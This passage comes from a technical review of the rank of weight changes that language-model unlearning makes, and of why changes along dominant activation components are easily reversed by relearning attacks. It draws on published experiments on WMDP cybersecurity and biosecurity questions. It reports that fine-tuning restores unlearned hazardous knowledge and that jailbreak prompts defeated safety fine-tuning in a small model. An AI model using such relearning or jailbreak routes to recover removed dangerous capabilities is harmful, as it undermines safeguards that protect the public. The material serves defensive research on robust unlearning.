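$$-\eta\,\frac{m_{ij}}{\sqrt{v_{ij}}+\varepsilon}.$$

*The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) describes this as dividing an estimate of the mean gradient by an estimate of its typical size. If the averages include only the current gradient and $\varepsilon$ is zero, the update depends only on the gradient's sign, and every weight moves the same distance. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) tested how much the individual scales matter by shuffling them among the weights or replacing them with their average. Both variants performed much like the original, so most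 of the performance seems to come from the signs. *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) also concludes that Adam behaves much like sign descent.

For a single fixed input, Adam still produces a rank-one change. Both $m_{ij}$ and $\sqrt{v_{ij}}$ contain the factor $|x_j|$, which cancels (apart from the tiny $\varepsilon$) and leaves only the sign of $x_j$. This changes the input direction, so an input of $(10, 1)$ produces a change along $(1, 1)$, 39 degrees away.

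With more than one input, the signs can have a higher rank than the gradient. The matrix on the left below is the sum of two outer products and has rank 2, while its sign pattern on the right has rank 3:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\4\\6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&3&5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1&-3\\3&1&-1\\5&3&1\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}1&-1&-1\\1&1&-1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

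Extending the same pattern to 4,096 rows and columns gives a gradient of rank 2 and a sign matrix of rank 4,096. But the sign matrix is still concentrated in a few directions, with a stable rank of about 2.5 and a 90% energy rank of 4.

Real gradients are less orderly. If the entries of a rank-$r$ gradient follow a bell curve around zero, the best $r$ directions of its sign matrix still hold at least $2/\pi$, or about 64%, of that matrix's energy. The stable rank is then at most about $1.6\,r$, but the remaining energy, up to 36%, can spread over thousands of directions and raise the 90% energy rank.

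*What really matters in matrix-whitening optimizers?* compares how evenly different optimizers treat the directions of an update. The spread of singular values was about 12 for Adam and 2 to 3 for SOAP, while Muon, which is designed to equalize them, made nearly all of them the same size. Adam therefore flattens the spectrum much less than Muon does, so unlearning with Muon should give steps that are far less concentrated in a few directions.

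### Retain losses

A retain loss adds outer products from a second set of inputs, so the weight change no longer has to lie in the span of the forget inputs, as it does under the lemma. How many directions this adds depends on the loss.

The ordinary prediction loss on the retain set contributes to the weight change from the first step. The KL divergence and RMU's retain term have zero gradient while the model still equals the original, so they contribute only after unlearning has changed the model's outputs or activations on the retain set.

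RMU's retain term adds no output directions if the trainer updates only one matrix and that matrix's output feeds directly into the activations that the loss compares. The term's gradient with respect to that output is proportional to the disturbance $h - h^0 = \Delta W x$, which lies in the output directions that $\Delta W$ already uses. The term can still change which inputs trigger those directions. When several matrices train together, it may also add new directions.

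### Rounding

Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with between two and three significant decimal digits. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of 0.00005 rounds to zero when the weight is saved. Near 0.01 the spacing is half as wide, and the same change rounds up to 0.00006. After rounding, a rank-one change with 0.00005 in every entry therefore has entries that vary with the sizes of the original weights, and the resulting matrix normally has full rank.

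Changes of this size are realistic. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, one Adam step moves a weight by about 0.00001, so a weight of 0.02 needs seven steps in the same direction before its saved value changes. If the trainer keeps no higher-precision copy of the weights during training, rounding erases each step separately and the weight never changes.

For larger changes, rounding acts more like random noise. Suppose a $4096 \times 4096$ change has rank one and entries of about 0.0002, and all the original weights are near 0.02. The change has a singular value of about 0.82. The rounding errors, typically 0.000035, add 4,095 more directions, none much stronger than 0.0045. They hold only 3% of the energy, so the stable rank and the 90% energy rank both stay near 1. But the exact rank becomes 4,096, and the entropy rank computed from singular values jumps to about 2,000. (Compressing a model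 to 4 bits makes the grid far coarser.)

### What each loss should produce

The four unlearning losses have different output gradients, so they should produce weight changes with different spectra. The predictions below are inferences from the argument so far, not published findings.

Gradient ascent should change the weights in very few directions at first. Its output gradient is small wherever the model already gives the next token a high probability, so the less probable tokens dominate the first steps. As training makes more tokens improbable, they contribute too, and the inputs drift further from their starting values. A long run should therefore produce a larger weight change that uses more directions.

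NPO only rescales each example's gradient, which changes the size of its outer products but not their directions. Examples that the model has already forgotten contribute less and less, while those it still remembers keep contributing, so NPO should produce a smaller weight change with somewhat more even singular values.

Gradient difference should give the least concentrated weight change of the four methods. It raises the loss on forget tokens and lowers it on retain tokens. The activations of the two sets largely overlap, so much of the dominant part they share should cancel in the update.

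The rank of RMU's weight change should depend on the scale $c$ of its fixed target. If $c\,u$ is much longer than the activations, the first steps push every forget token's activation the same way, and a matrix that writes directly into the target layer should receive a change of nearly rank one, with $u$ as its output direction. If $c\,u$ is short, the push depends mainly on the activations, and the change should share their several main directions. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* assumes this second case when it treats the target as small noise. Even with a long target, the change should eventually need more directions, because bringing all tokens to one point also requires removing the differences between them.

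### How far the argument goes

The theory gives reason to expect a few strong directions and a long, weak tail, which means a low stable rank and, after full fine-tuning, an exact rank close to the maximum. It doesn't predict the number of strong directions, which depends on the activations, the degree of cancellation and the optimizer. A measured entropy rank in the thousands would not refute the argument, since the tail alone can produce one.

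A low stable rank wouldn't be a sign of forgetting either. The first step of gradient ascent is the negative of the first step of ordinary fine-tuning on the same text, so the two steps have the same singular values even though they change the text's probability in opposite directions. The derivation also gives no reason to think that a concentrated change removes knowledge rather than suppressing it.

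## What measurements of weight changes show

There is very little direct evidence on the rank of the weight changes that unlearning makes. No published work appears to report the singular values, stable rank or entropy rank of these changes, or to test truncating them, for a language model unlearned with gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO or RMU. The closest measurement comes from a tiny model trained on invented facts. Most of the other evidence comes from fine-tuning that teaches a model something new.

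### One measurement in a small model

In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained a 31-million-parameter model from scratch on sentences about 120,000 made-up subjects. Each subject has six attributes, like a birthplace or an employer, and each attribute takes one of 400 values. The model's activation vectors have 256 entries, so no weight change can have a rank above 256.

They then fully fine-tuned the model to change one fact, change ten facts in the same way, change ten facts in different ways, or "forget" an attribute by giving every subject the same value for it. The forgetting run also used the ordinary prediction loss on the new answer, so it replaced the old answers, whereas gradient ascent only makes them unlikely.

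For each matrix, Iofinova and Alistarh counted the directions needed to capture 95% of $\Delta W$. They don't say whether they squared the singular values before computing that percentage. After one edited fact, the count was under 40. After any of the three larger changes, it was much higher, especially in the feed-forward matrices.

The number of facts may not be the cause of the additional directions. The training set for ten edits combined ten single-edit sets, so it had about 8,750 examples instead of 875, and the run was longer. More than half of the examples were random facts the model was supposed to keep. Iofinova and Alistarh suspect the additional directions partly reflect overfitting to those facts. A retain set could spread an unlearning change over more directions in the same way.

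A high count also doesn't mean that the edit needed that many directions. When Iofinova and Alistarh trained only some of the layers, the count for the larger changes fell, in some cases tenfold, and the edits could still succeed. A rank-32 adapter was enough to change ten facts in the same way, although full fine-tuning used many more directions for the same edit. Forgetting a whole attribute was harder. Adapters of rank 128 and full fine-tuning worked best, but the model's accuracy on everything else fell from 95% to between 70% and 80%.

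### Ordinary fine-tuning

There are better measurements for ordinary fine-tuning. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al.) reports the 90% energy rank of each weight change in Llama-2-7B during training on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code. At the earliest checkpoint, after 250 million tokens, the ranks were already 10 to 100 times those of typical adapters. For a typical adapter rank of 16, that means ranks of 160 to 1,600.

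The ranks grew with further training. They were higher in feed-forward matrices than in attention matrices, and lower in the first and last layers than in the middle. The change in one attention matrix needed about 2,000 of 4,096 directions, and its spectrum was nearly the same as that of the original weights, except in scale.

Biderman and colleagues caution that full fine-tuning may not find low-rank solutions that exist. They also didn't measure the spectra after fine-tuning on question-answer pairs, which is closer to most unlearning. In that setting, a rank-256 adapter did as well as full fine-tuning, solving 49.8% of a set of programming problems compared with 49.7%. After training on raw code, the best scores were 22.4% for the adapter and 26.3% for full fine-tuning.

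Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, measured the entropy rank of weight changes in RoBERTa-base, a small language model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. With full fine-tuning, the entropy rank was consistently above 400, out of a maximum of 768. Adapters trained on the same task stayed far below the maximum their rank allowed. A rank-768 adapter had an entropy rank above 100 when its scaling constant $\alpha$ was twice the adapter rank, but below 50 when $\alpha$ was 8.

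The table compares these results with square random matrices, using the same random-matrix theory as before. All values are shares of the maximum rank.

| Weight change | Measure | Result | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edited fact, 31-million-parameter model | 95% rank | under 16% | at least 61% |
| Python code, one attention matrix of Llama-2-7B | 90% energy rank | about 49% | 51% |
| Sentence pairs, RoBERTa-base | Entropy rank | above 52% | 81% |

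Only the single edit has a rank clearly far below that of noise. The Llama-2-7B change looks almost random by its 90% energy rank, but that measure can easily miss a strong direction. If one direction holds 5% of the energy of a $4096 \times 4096$ change and the rest is noise, the 90% energy rank is about 2,060, close to the 2,090 of pure noise, but the stable rank is 20, compared with about 1,020 for noise. None of the three measurements includes the stable rank.

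### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues also looked for new directions in the complete fine-tuned matrix, $W_0 + \Delta W$. They took the SVD of this matrix and of $W_0$, then compared each of the ten strongest output directions of the fine-tuned matrix with every output direction of the original. If the highest cosine similarity was below a threshold, such as 0.5, they called the direction an intruder dimension. It is strong in the new matrix but doesn't resemble any single direction of the old one. (It can still be a mixture of many old directions. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector can have a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each of 4,096 perpendicular directions.)

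In Llama-2-7B, adapters of ranks up to 256 produced intruder dimensions, while full fine-tuning almost never did. A rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics produced none. Higher learning rates produced more intruder dimensions. Abitante and colleagues unlearned through adapters at learning rates well above those of full fine-tuning. Intruder dimensions may therefore be common after such unlearning, but Shuttleworth and colleagues didn't test unlearned models.

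To find out what intruder dimensions do, they changed the strength of the top one in each matrix:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Here $\sigma_i$, $u_i$ and $v_i$ come from the SVD of the fine-tuned matrix. Setting $\lambda = 1$ leaves the matrix unchanged, and $\lambda = 0$ removes the intruder dimension. They measured accuracy on the new task and loss on general text. The rise in this loss during fine-tuning is often called forgetting, but unlike the forgetting in unlearning, it is unintended.

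In a rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics, weakening the intruder dimensions to $\lambda = 0.3$ undid a third of the rise in loss on general text and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. At rank 16, the same setting undid 46.5% of the rise but lowered accuracy by 15%. Removing them almost completely ($\lambda = 0.1$) from RoBERTa adapters trained on sentence pairs lowered accuracy by 18.7% at rank 1 and 5.1% at rank 8. Weakening a neighbouring direction from the original weights instead raised the loss on general text. The intruder dimensions therefore caused part of the damage, but in low-rank adapters they also contributed to the new skill.

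Whether a weight change produces an intruder dimension depends on its size and directions as well as its rank. Adding the rank-1 matrix $s\,vv^{\top}$ to a square $W_0$, with a random unit vector $v$ and an $s$ larger than every singular value of $W_0$, normally produces one. Adding $s\,u_1v_1^{\top}$, which also has rank 1, only strengthens an existing direction if $u_1$ and $v_1$ are the top left and right singular vectors of $W_0$.

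### When a few directions carry the behaviour

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied a case closer to unlearning. They trained a model with about three million parameters to follow instructions in an artificial language, then trained it to answer unsafe instructions with a meaningless "null" token. One of their three methods minimized the loss on the null answer minus a multiple of the loss on the original answer, so it included a gradient-ascent term. With the better learning rate, the model gave the null answer to unsafe instructions with 99.9% accuracy.

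Jain and colleagues then took the SVD of the weight change in the feed-forward matrices of the last two layers. For each of the top 15 directions, they computed the amount by which the direction moves the output, $\sigma_i\,v_i^{\top}a$, where $a$ is the input activation scaled to length 1. For the strongest directions, this amount was large on unsafe inputs and close to zero on safe ones. During training, the effect of the strongest direction grew on unsafe inputs but stayed small on safe ones.

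The change did not affect inputs whose activations lay outside these directions. Jailbreak prompts produced activations much like those of safe inputs. With the two strongest kinds of jailbreak, the model again carried out unsafe instructions with about 98% accuracy, so the training had suppressed the ability without removing it.

They also found that the change wrote mostly to output directions that the original matrix didn't use. The shape of the matrix explains part of this. It maps 192 numbers to 768, so at least 576 output dimensions are unused, and even a random direction would have about 75% of its energy there. But the shape doesn't explain why safety training used these dimensions more than ordinary instruction training did.

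This finding is compatible with full fine-tuning producing no intruder dimensions. If the ten largest singular values of the original matrix are all above 20 and the largest singular value of $\Delta W$ is 0.8, a new direction from $\Delta W$ is far too weak to rank among the top ten singular directions of their sum.

Jain and colleagues don't say how many directions the change spanned in total. They also checked some results on Llama models, but they compared base models with chat models, which differ in more than safety training.

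Other evidence suggests that a few directions can be enough. *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) describes removing a question-answering skill by identifying a small subspace for it. Ranks above 4 gave full performance, while lower ranks removed the skill less well and did more harm to a similar one. The method is designed to make a low-rank change, so these results don't show what gradient training would produce. Zhong and Raghunathan studied models that others had already put through unlearning, and detected questions on the unlearned topics from 20 directions per matrix.

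### How a full-rank change can act through few directions

A change can have full rank and still act mainly through a few directions, because any single input feels only a limited effect from the weak ones. For an input $x$, leaving out all but the top $k$ directions alters the layer's output by at most

$$\lVert (\Delta W - \Delta W_k)\,x \rVert \le \sigma_{k+1}\lVert x \rVert .$$

The bound doesn't depend on how many directions were left out. In the earlier example, the singular values were 8, 4 and 2, followed by 4,093 values of 0.05. The weak directions together can change the output by at most 0.05 times the length of the input, while the strongest direction alone can change it by up to 8 times that length.

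The stable rank gives the contrast between the most affected input and a typical one. A randomly oriented input of length 1 moves the output by about $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of input dimensions. The largest possible movement is $\sigma_1$, so the ratio is

$$\frac{\sigma_1}{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F/\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{\mathrm{sr}(\Delta W)}} .$$

This is about 53 in the example but only 2 for a square random matrix. For the noise with one direction holding 5% of the energy, it is 14. Such a change would have an energy rank close to that of a random matrix but could still affect a narrow class of inputs far more than others. So the high ranks Biderman and colleagues found don't conflict with the few strong directions Jain and colleagues found.

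Truncation tests support this interpretation. When Ryu and colleagues kept only the top 64 directions of the weight changes from full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-Large, the average score fell by less than one point. The comparison is only approximate because the entropy rank above 400 comes from the smaller RoBERTa-base.

The weak directions may still matter for unlearning. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) analyses the gradient during unlearning, which combines a forget gradient $G_f$ and a retain gradient $G_r$. Along an input direction $v_i$ of the combined gradient,

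$$G_f v_i + G_r v_i = \sigma_i u_i .$$

If $\sigma_i$ is small but the two terms on the left are large, they must nearly cancel. For example, the forget loss might contribute 5 and the retain loss $-4.9$, leaving 0.1. A weak direction can therefore be one where forgetting and retaining conflict. Discarding such directions from the finished change could upset the balance between them, although this analysis covers the gradient and not $\Delta W$ itself.

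### Whether unlearning should look the same

Unlearning runs are much shorter than the code training that Biderman and colleagues measured. Even at 100 tokens per question-answer pair, ten passes through the 400 pairs in TOFU's 10% forget set would cover only 400,000 tokens, about 1/600 of the number at their earliest checkpoint. The rank of the weight changes they measured grew with training, so unlearning should produce lower-rank changes. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* also argues that gradient ascent and NPO mostly push activations along their dominant components, which would favour a weight change concentrated in a few directions.

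A small forget set does not guarantee a low-rank weight change. In Iofinova and Alistarh's model, just ten facts produced a high-rank change. Retain data, Adam and rounding can each add weak directions to the weight change.

Developers can also shape the spectrum through the optimizer. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reports an experiment on Llama-3.2-1B with TOFU's 10% forget set. Each update started from a matrix $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, and the experimenters used

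$$\Delta W_p = -\eta\,\frac{U\Sigma^p V^{\top}}{\mathrm{RMS}(U\Sigma^p V^{\top})},$$

where RMS is the typical size of an entry. At $p = 1$ the update keeps its original spectrum, and at $p = 0$ all its nonzero singular values are equal. The division by RMS keeps the size of the update the same. Flatter updates preserved more of the model's general usefulness under NPO and under both other objectives in the comparison. Unlearning therefore doesn't require concentrated updates, and two runs with the same loss may differ greatly in rank.

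Methods can also control the directions of a weight change. *RepSelect* (2026) removes the high-variance directions from both activations and output gradients before combining them into an update, so the update has almost no effect on inputs along those directions.

The theory predicts a low stable rank, possibly alongside high energy and entropy ranks. This therefore remains plausible for short full fine-tuning runs on small forget sets, but the studies of ordinary fine-tuning can't confirm it or rule it out.

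### A decisive measurement

Public models would allow a direct test. Zhong and Raghunathan list three: a model fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter, a version of Zephyr unlearned with RMU, and Circuit Breaker, which was trained to redirect its internal representations of harmful content. A tester could subtract the original weights from each model's weights and compute the singular values of the difference, without training anything. They would first have to confirm that they have the right original checkpoint and that the developers didn't use an adapter.

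For every changed matrix, the tester should publish the full spectrum, both norms, and the stable, entropy and 90% energy ranks. Alongside these, the tester should give the same measurements for noise and for a matched control fine-tune with the same optimizer and number format.

The tester should then run the truncation test, with its control for size, keeping only the top 1, 4, 16, 64 and then 256 directions, and measure forget-set accuracy, retain-set accuracy and relearning each time. Deleting the top directions instead, and keeping the rest, would show whether forgetting depends on them.

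If the 16 strongest directions per matrix reproduced both accuracies and the relearning speed, the change would be low-rank in the sense that matters for unlearning, even if its entropy rank were in the thousands. If the truncated model matched both accuracies but relearned faster, the weaker directions would be helping to make the forgetting harder to reverse.

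## Why changes along dominant directions are easily relearned

Two weight changes with the same rank and size can give very different results in a relearning test, because fine-tuning reverses changes along some directions much faster than along others. Most of the evidence comes from the network's activations. A layer's principal components $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are the perpendicular directions along which its activation vectors, taken over every token of the forget set, vary most around their mean. They are ordered by falling variance $\sigma_1^2 \ge \sigma_2^2 \ge \dots$, where $\sigma_k$ in this section is the standard deviation of the activations along $v_k$, not a singular value of $\Delta W$. The first few are the dominant components, and the rest are the minor ones.

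### Change and recovery, component by component

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues tracked each component through unlearning and relearning. They unlearned WMDP's cybersecurity questions from Llama-3.1-8B, then ran Deeb and Roger's relearning test with 80% of the questions in T and 20% in V. They recorded the feed-forward output in all 32 layers before unlearning ($h_0$), after unlearning ($h_u$) and after relearning ($h_r$).

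The change ratio is a component's share of the total movement during unlearning:

$$\text{change}_k = \frac{|\langle h_u - h_0,\, v_k\rangle|}{\sum_j |\langle h_u - h_0,\, v_j\rangle|}.$$

The recovery ratio is the part of that movement that relearning reverses:

$$\text{recovery}_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_0,\, v_k\rangle}.$$

If an activation's component along $v_k$ is 10 in the original model, 2 after unlearning and 9 after relearning, the recovery ratio is $(2-9)/(2-10) = 0.875$. A ratio of 1 means that relearning fully reversed the change, and 0 means that it reversed none of it.

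With gradient difference, most of the change was in the dominant components, which often recovered by more than 90%. The minor components changed little and recovered much less. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern with NPO, with RMU and with a fourth loss, MLP Breaking, which trains the feed-forward output to become perpendicular to its original value. The pattern also held when they repeated the experiment with a quarter, half or three quarters of the forget set.

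The recovery figures are less reliable for minor components than for dominant ones. The ratio for a minor component has a small denominator, so any incidental drift in the weights during relearning can change the ratio a lot.

### Two theorems

Xiao and colleagues derive both observations from the variances $\sigma_k^2$. Their first theorem is that the average squared change along a component is proportional to its variance, apart from a small remainder of order $\tau^2$:

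$$\mathbb{E}\big[\langle h_u - h_0,\, v_k\rangle^2\big] \propto \sigma_k^2 + O(\tau^2).$$

RMU with a short target is the simplest case because its push mostly follows the activations and so falls largely along the dominant components. For gradient ascent and NPO, the proof reaches the same result by treating the gradient as approximately linear in the activation. The change ratio uses absolute values instead of squares, so it should follow $\sigma_k$, which falls more slowly than the variance.

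The second theorem covers relearning. After $T$ steps,

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $c$ is now a positive constant that depends on the learning rate. The relearning data vary along much the same directions as the forget set, so they produce strong gradients along the dominant components and weak ones along the rest.

Suppose a dominant component has $\sigma = 10$, a minor one has $\sigma = 1$, and $c = 0.001$. By the first theorem, unlearning moves activations about ten times as far along the dominant component, say 10 units compared with 1. After 30 relearning steps, the dominant component has recovered by $1 - e^{-3}$, or 95%, and the minor one by $1 - e^{-0.03}$, or 3%. The remaining change is now larger along the minor component, at 0.97 units compared with 0.5 along the dominant one. The minor component would need 3,000 steps to recover by 95%.

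Both theorems rest on a linearized model of training, in which activations respond linearly to small weight changes. The proofs also assume that a step on one token moves every token's activation by the same vector. If this were exactly true, selective forgetting would be impossible, because retain-set activations would move as far as forget-set activations. Xiao and colleagues defend this model of training as a first approximation for short runs with small steps. It does not cover RMU with a long target, where the fixed direction $u$ mostly determines which way activations are pushed.

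The recovery formula also tends to 1 for every component as $T$ grows, so by itself it only predicts a delay. To explain why minor components might never recover, the paper adds an argument about noise. Let $\rho_k$ be the share of the variance along $v_k$ that texts on the same topic have in common. In a batch of $B$ examples, the ratio of signal to noise in the relearning gradient is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{B\,\rho_k}{1-\rho_k}}.$$

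With 16 examples, this is 12 when $\rho_k = 0.9$ and 0.4 when $\rho_k = 0.01$. If minor components mostly encode details specific to one text, training on T teaches the model little about the values of those components for V. The argument depends on $\rho_k$ being near 1 for dominant components and near 0 for minor ones, which is plausible but needs to be measured.

### From activations to the weight change

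A related derivation in the same paper applies to $\Delta W$ directly. Split the change into rank-one pieces $u_j v_i^{\top}$, where the $v_i$ are now the main directions of the layer's inputs on the relearning data and the $u_j$ are the main directions of its output gradients. Let $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_j$ be the average squared sizes of the inputs and gradients along them. If the loss is roughly quadratic around the original weights, relearning with learning rate $\eta$ shrinks each piece by the factor

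$$(1 - \eta\,\alpha_i\,\beta_j)^T.$$

After 30 steps with $\eta = 0.01$ and $\beta_j = 1$, a piece with $\alpha_i = 10$ keeps 4% of its size, while a piece with $\alpha_i = 0.1$ keeps 97%.

This formula doesn't depend on the rank of the change, because each piece decays at its own rate. In this model, a rank-one change along a minor pair of directions would outlast a change along hundreds of dominant pairs.

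The experiments with low-rank adapters fit that prediction. Xiao and colleagues repeated the cybersecurity experiment with adapters of rank 8, 16, 32 and 64, under gradient difference, NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking. In all sixteen combinations, the dominant components took most of the change and recovered the most, just as they had with full fine-tuning, where the number of directions was not capped. These results come from plots of activations, which don't show how much knowledge each adapter-trained model recovered.

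### Moving the change into minor components

If dominant components recover because of their variance, unlearning that avoids them should last longer. Xiao and colleagues tested this with minor component unlearning (MCU), which deletes the dominant part of every activation before computing the forget loss:

$$P_{\perp}(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\langle h, v_k\rangle\,v_k .$$

Here $v_0$ is the direction of the mean activation, and $v_1$ to $v_{K-1}$ are the top principal components. MLP Breaking, for example, trains the model to make $P_{\perp}(h)$ perpendicular to $P_{\perp}(h_0)$, and the loss doesn't reward changes to the part that $P_{\perp}$ removes.

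They combined MCU with an earlier technique, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), which modifies the weight update instead of the loss. CIR removes high-variance directions from the layer's inputs and output gradients before multiplying them. The table gives accuracy on the held-out cybersecurity questions and scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam used to measure damage to general ability.

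| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

Relearning restored 90% of the accuracy that RMU removed, but only 18% of the accuracy removed by the combination of MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU. The combination also barely changed the MMLU score, while RMU lowered it by 12 points.

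MCU alone lowered RMU's accuracy after relearning only from 54.6 to 53.9, and most of the gain for MLP Breaking came from CIR. CIR also avoids high-variance directions, so the results still support avoiding them, but filtering the weight update seems to matter more than rewriting the loss.

Combining sharpness-aware minimization with MLP Breaking and CIR did better on this dataset, holding accuracy after relearning to 28.5. At each step, sharpness-aware minimization first shifts the weights slightly towards relearning, then computes the unlearning update from there. MCU did better on the biosecurity questions, with an accuracy of 26.4 against 31.4 for the combination, and on a set of dated historical events, with 30.9 against 36.9.

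The test sets are also small. V had about 41 of the 203 cybersecurity questions, so each was worth more than two points. Scores are the average probability of the right answer, so they are smoother than a count of correct answers, but a three-point gap between two methods still means little.

### The same number of directions, chosen differently

MCU's benefit seems to depend on which directions are deleted, not just how many. Xiao and colleagues kept MLP Breaking and CIR fixed and varied only the deleted set. On the cybersecurity questions, accuracy after relearning was 37.2 with nothing deleted. It was 31.6 when they deleted the mean and the top 31 components, but barely changed when they deleted components 33 to 64 (36.9) or 32 random perpendicular directions (37.6). On the biosecurity questions, where they deleted eight directions, the corresponding scores were 29.7, 26.4, 29.3 and 29.7.

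Every run deleted the same number of directions, so that number can't explain the differences. The model with the top directions deleted had forgotten less before relearning (it scored 25.9, against 19.6 and 19.9 for the others), which makes its lower final score more impressive. Adding MCU also cut the final score from 38.9 to 32.6 in a separate comparison between checkpoints with nearly equal accuracy before relearning.

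It is less clear how many top directions to delete. On the cybersecurity questions, deleting the mean and one component gave 32.4, nearly as good as deleting 32 directions. On the biosecurity questions, the same setting gave 36.7, which is worse than deleting nothing, while deleting four directions gave 24.3. That test set has about 29 questions, so some of this variation is probably noise.

The control compares directions deleted from the activations, but it doesn't fix the rank of the resulting $\Delta W$, which could still differ between runs. A stricter control would truncate each final $\Delta W$ to the same rank and rescale it to the same size before relearning.

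### Where the updates land

*RepSelect*, by Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, measures weight changes directly. It looks at the input side of each feed-forward matrix and asks how much of $\Delta W$ acts on the dominant components of the forget-set inputs. Let the columns of $V_k$ be the top $k$ components. The measure is

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta W\,V_{50}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert \Delta W\,V_{400}\rVert_F^2}.$$

In layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, after unlearning on biosecurity, this share was 33% to 41% for gradient difference, NPO and two other common methods. It was 34% for a relearning run of 50 fine-tuning steps and about 6% for RepSelect, the paper's own method. The comparison did not include RMU.

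Each percentage is a share of the change's energy within the 400 components analysed, not of its total energy. If only a quarter of a change's energy lies within those 400, a share of 40% is 10% of the total. An update spread evenly over the 400 would have 12.5% of this energy in the top 50, which is the natural baseline. Compared with that even spread, the standard methods put about three times as much energy into the top 50 components, and RepSelect puts in about half as much.

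The contrast was larger in Qwen3.5-9B, where the standard methods and the relearning run scored 50% to 62% and RepSelect about 4%. It was smaller in Llama-3.2-3B, where the relearning run scored 17% to 27%, depending on the layer, and RepSelect scored 8% to 12%, close to an even spread.

Two updates can lie within the same 50 directions and still be perpendicular, so these shares alone don't show that relearning reverses the unlearning change. The recovery ratios of Xiao and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence.

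Sondej, Yang and Mahdi argue against editing the top components because they also matter for retain text. The top ten hold 4.5% of the variance of retain-set inputs, or about 0.45% each, while components 300 to 400 hold about 0.036% each. A change of a given size therefore does more damage along the top components. Yet the forget and retain sets also differ most in the share of variance these components hold, so a dominant component can still be characteristic of the forbidden subject. The top ten's share of variance is 4.3 times as large in the forget set as in the retain set, compared with 1.4 times for components 300 to 400. Translated into vocabulary, several dominant components correspond to words such as "virus", "RNA" and "outbreaks", while the minor ones respond to particular facts, such as who developed a technique for a certain virus strain.

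### How RepSelect damps the top directions

RepSelect adds up the gradient of the forget loss over the whole forget set, computes its SVD, and weakens the 512 strongest directions before changing any weights. Let $\lambda_i$ be the singular values of this gradient and $\lambda_{\min}$ the smallest of the top 512. For an input $a$ with component $\langle a, v_i\rangle$ along the $i$-th direction, the damped input is

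$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{512}\Big(1 - \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\Big)\langle a, v_i\rangle\, v_i .$$

This multiplies each component by $\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_i$, so the 512th direction keeps its full component and a direction 100 times as strong keeps 1%. The method damps the output gradients in the same way and then makes a single update.

Damping both sides multiplies each of the top singular values by $(\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_i)^2$, so $\lambda_i$ becomes $\lambda_{\min}^2/\lambda_i$. For example, if a gradient has singular values 100, 10, 1, 0.9 and 0.8, damping the top three changes them to 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and leaves the other two unchanged. The strongest direction becomes the weakest, and the stable rank rises from 1.01 to 2.46.

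If dominant directions make unlearning changes concentrated, a method that avoids them, as RepSelect does, should produce a change with a much higher stable rank. RepSelect's success could therefore come from which directions it changes, how many it changes, or both.

An experiment with separate ranges of directions has the same limitation. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi confined the update to one range of gradient components at a time, and updates in the lower-variance ranges generally caused more forgetting and less recovery. But the last range included everything beyond the top 1,024 components, so it contained far more directions than a narrow range near the top. In one case, unlearning descriptions of animal abuse in Qwen3.5-9B, updates in the high-variance ranges caused more forgetting at first, but this advantage disappeared during relearning.

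### How well RepSelect survives relearning

The main results use the average probability that the model gives each token of the correct answer. All methods had to stop at the same small amount of disruption, measured by the KL divergence on Wikipedia text. The biosecurity results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Model | Before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.0% | 16.8% |
| NPO | 13.7% | 14.8% |
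| RepSelect | 2.0% | 3.8% |

Across three models and five datasets, RepSelect's reduction in this probability after relearning was 4 to 40 times that of the best standard method, with a median of 10.

Much of the gap existed before relearning began. Under the disruption limit, NPO had removed very little knowledge, so its high final score is weak evidence of how quickly its change reverses. Relearning reversed about 35% of NPO's small reduction from the original model's 16.8%, and about 12% of RepSelect's large one. The standard methods stayed above 11% even with a limit 30 times as high. RepSelect reached 0.5% at that setting, but the model's MMLU score fell from 71% to 49%.

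Unlearning a tendency was harder than unlearning facts. RepSelect lowered Llama-3.1-8B's per-token probability of harmful answers about animal abuse to 12.8%, but relearning raised it to 17.8%, only about an eighth below the level without unlearning. Over a 50-token answer, this difference still makes the full answer about a thousand times less likely, since $0.87^{50}$ is about 0.001.

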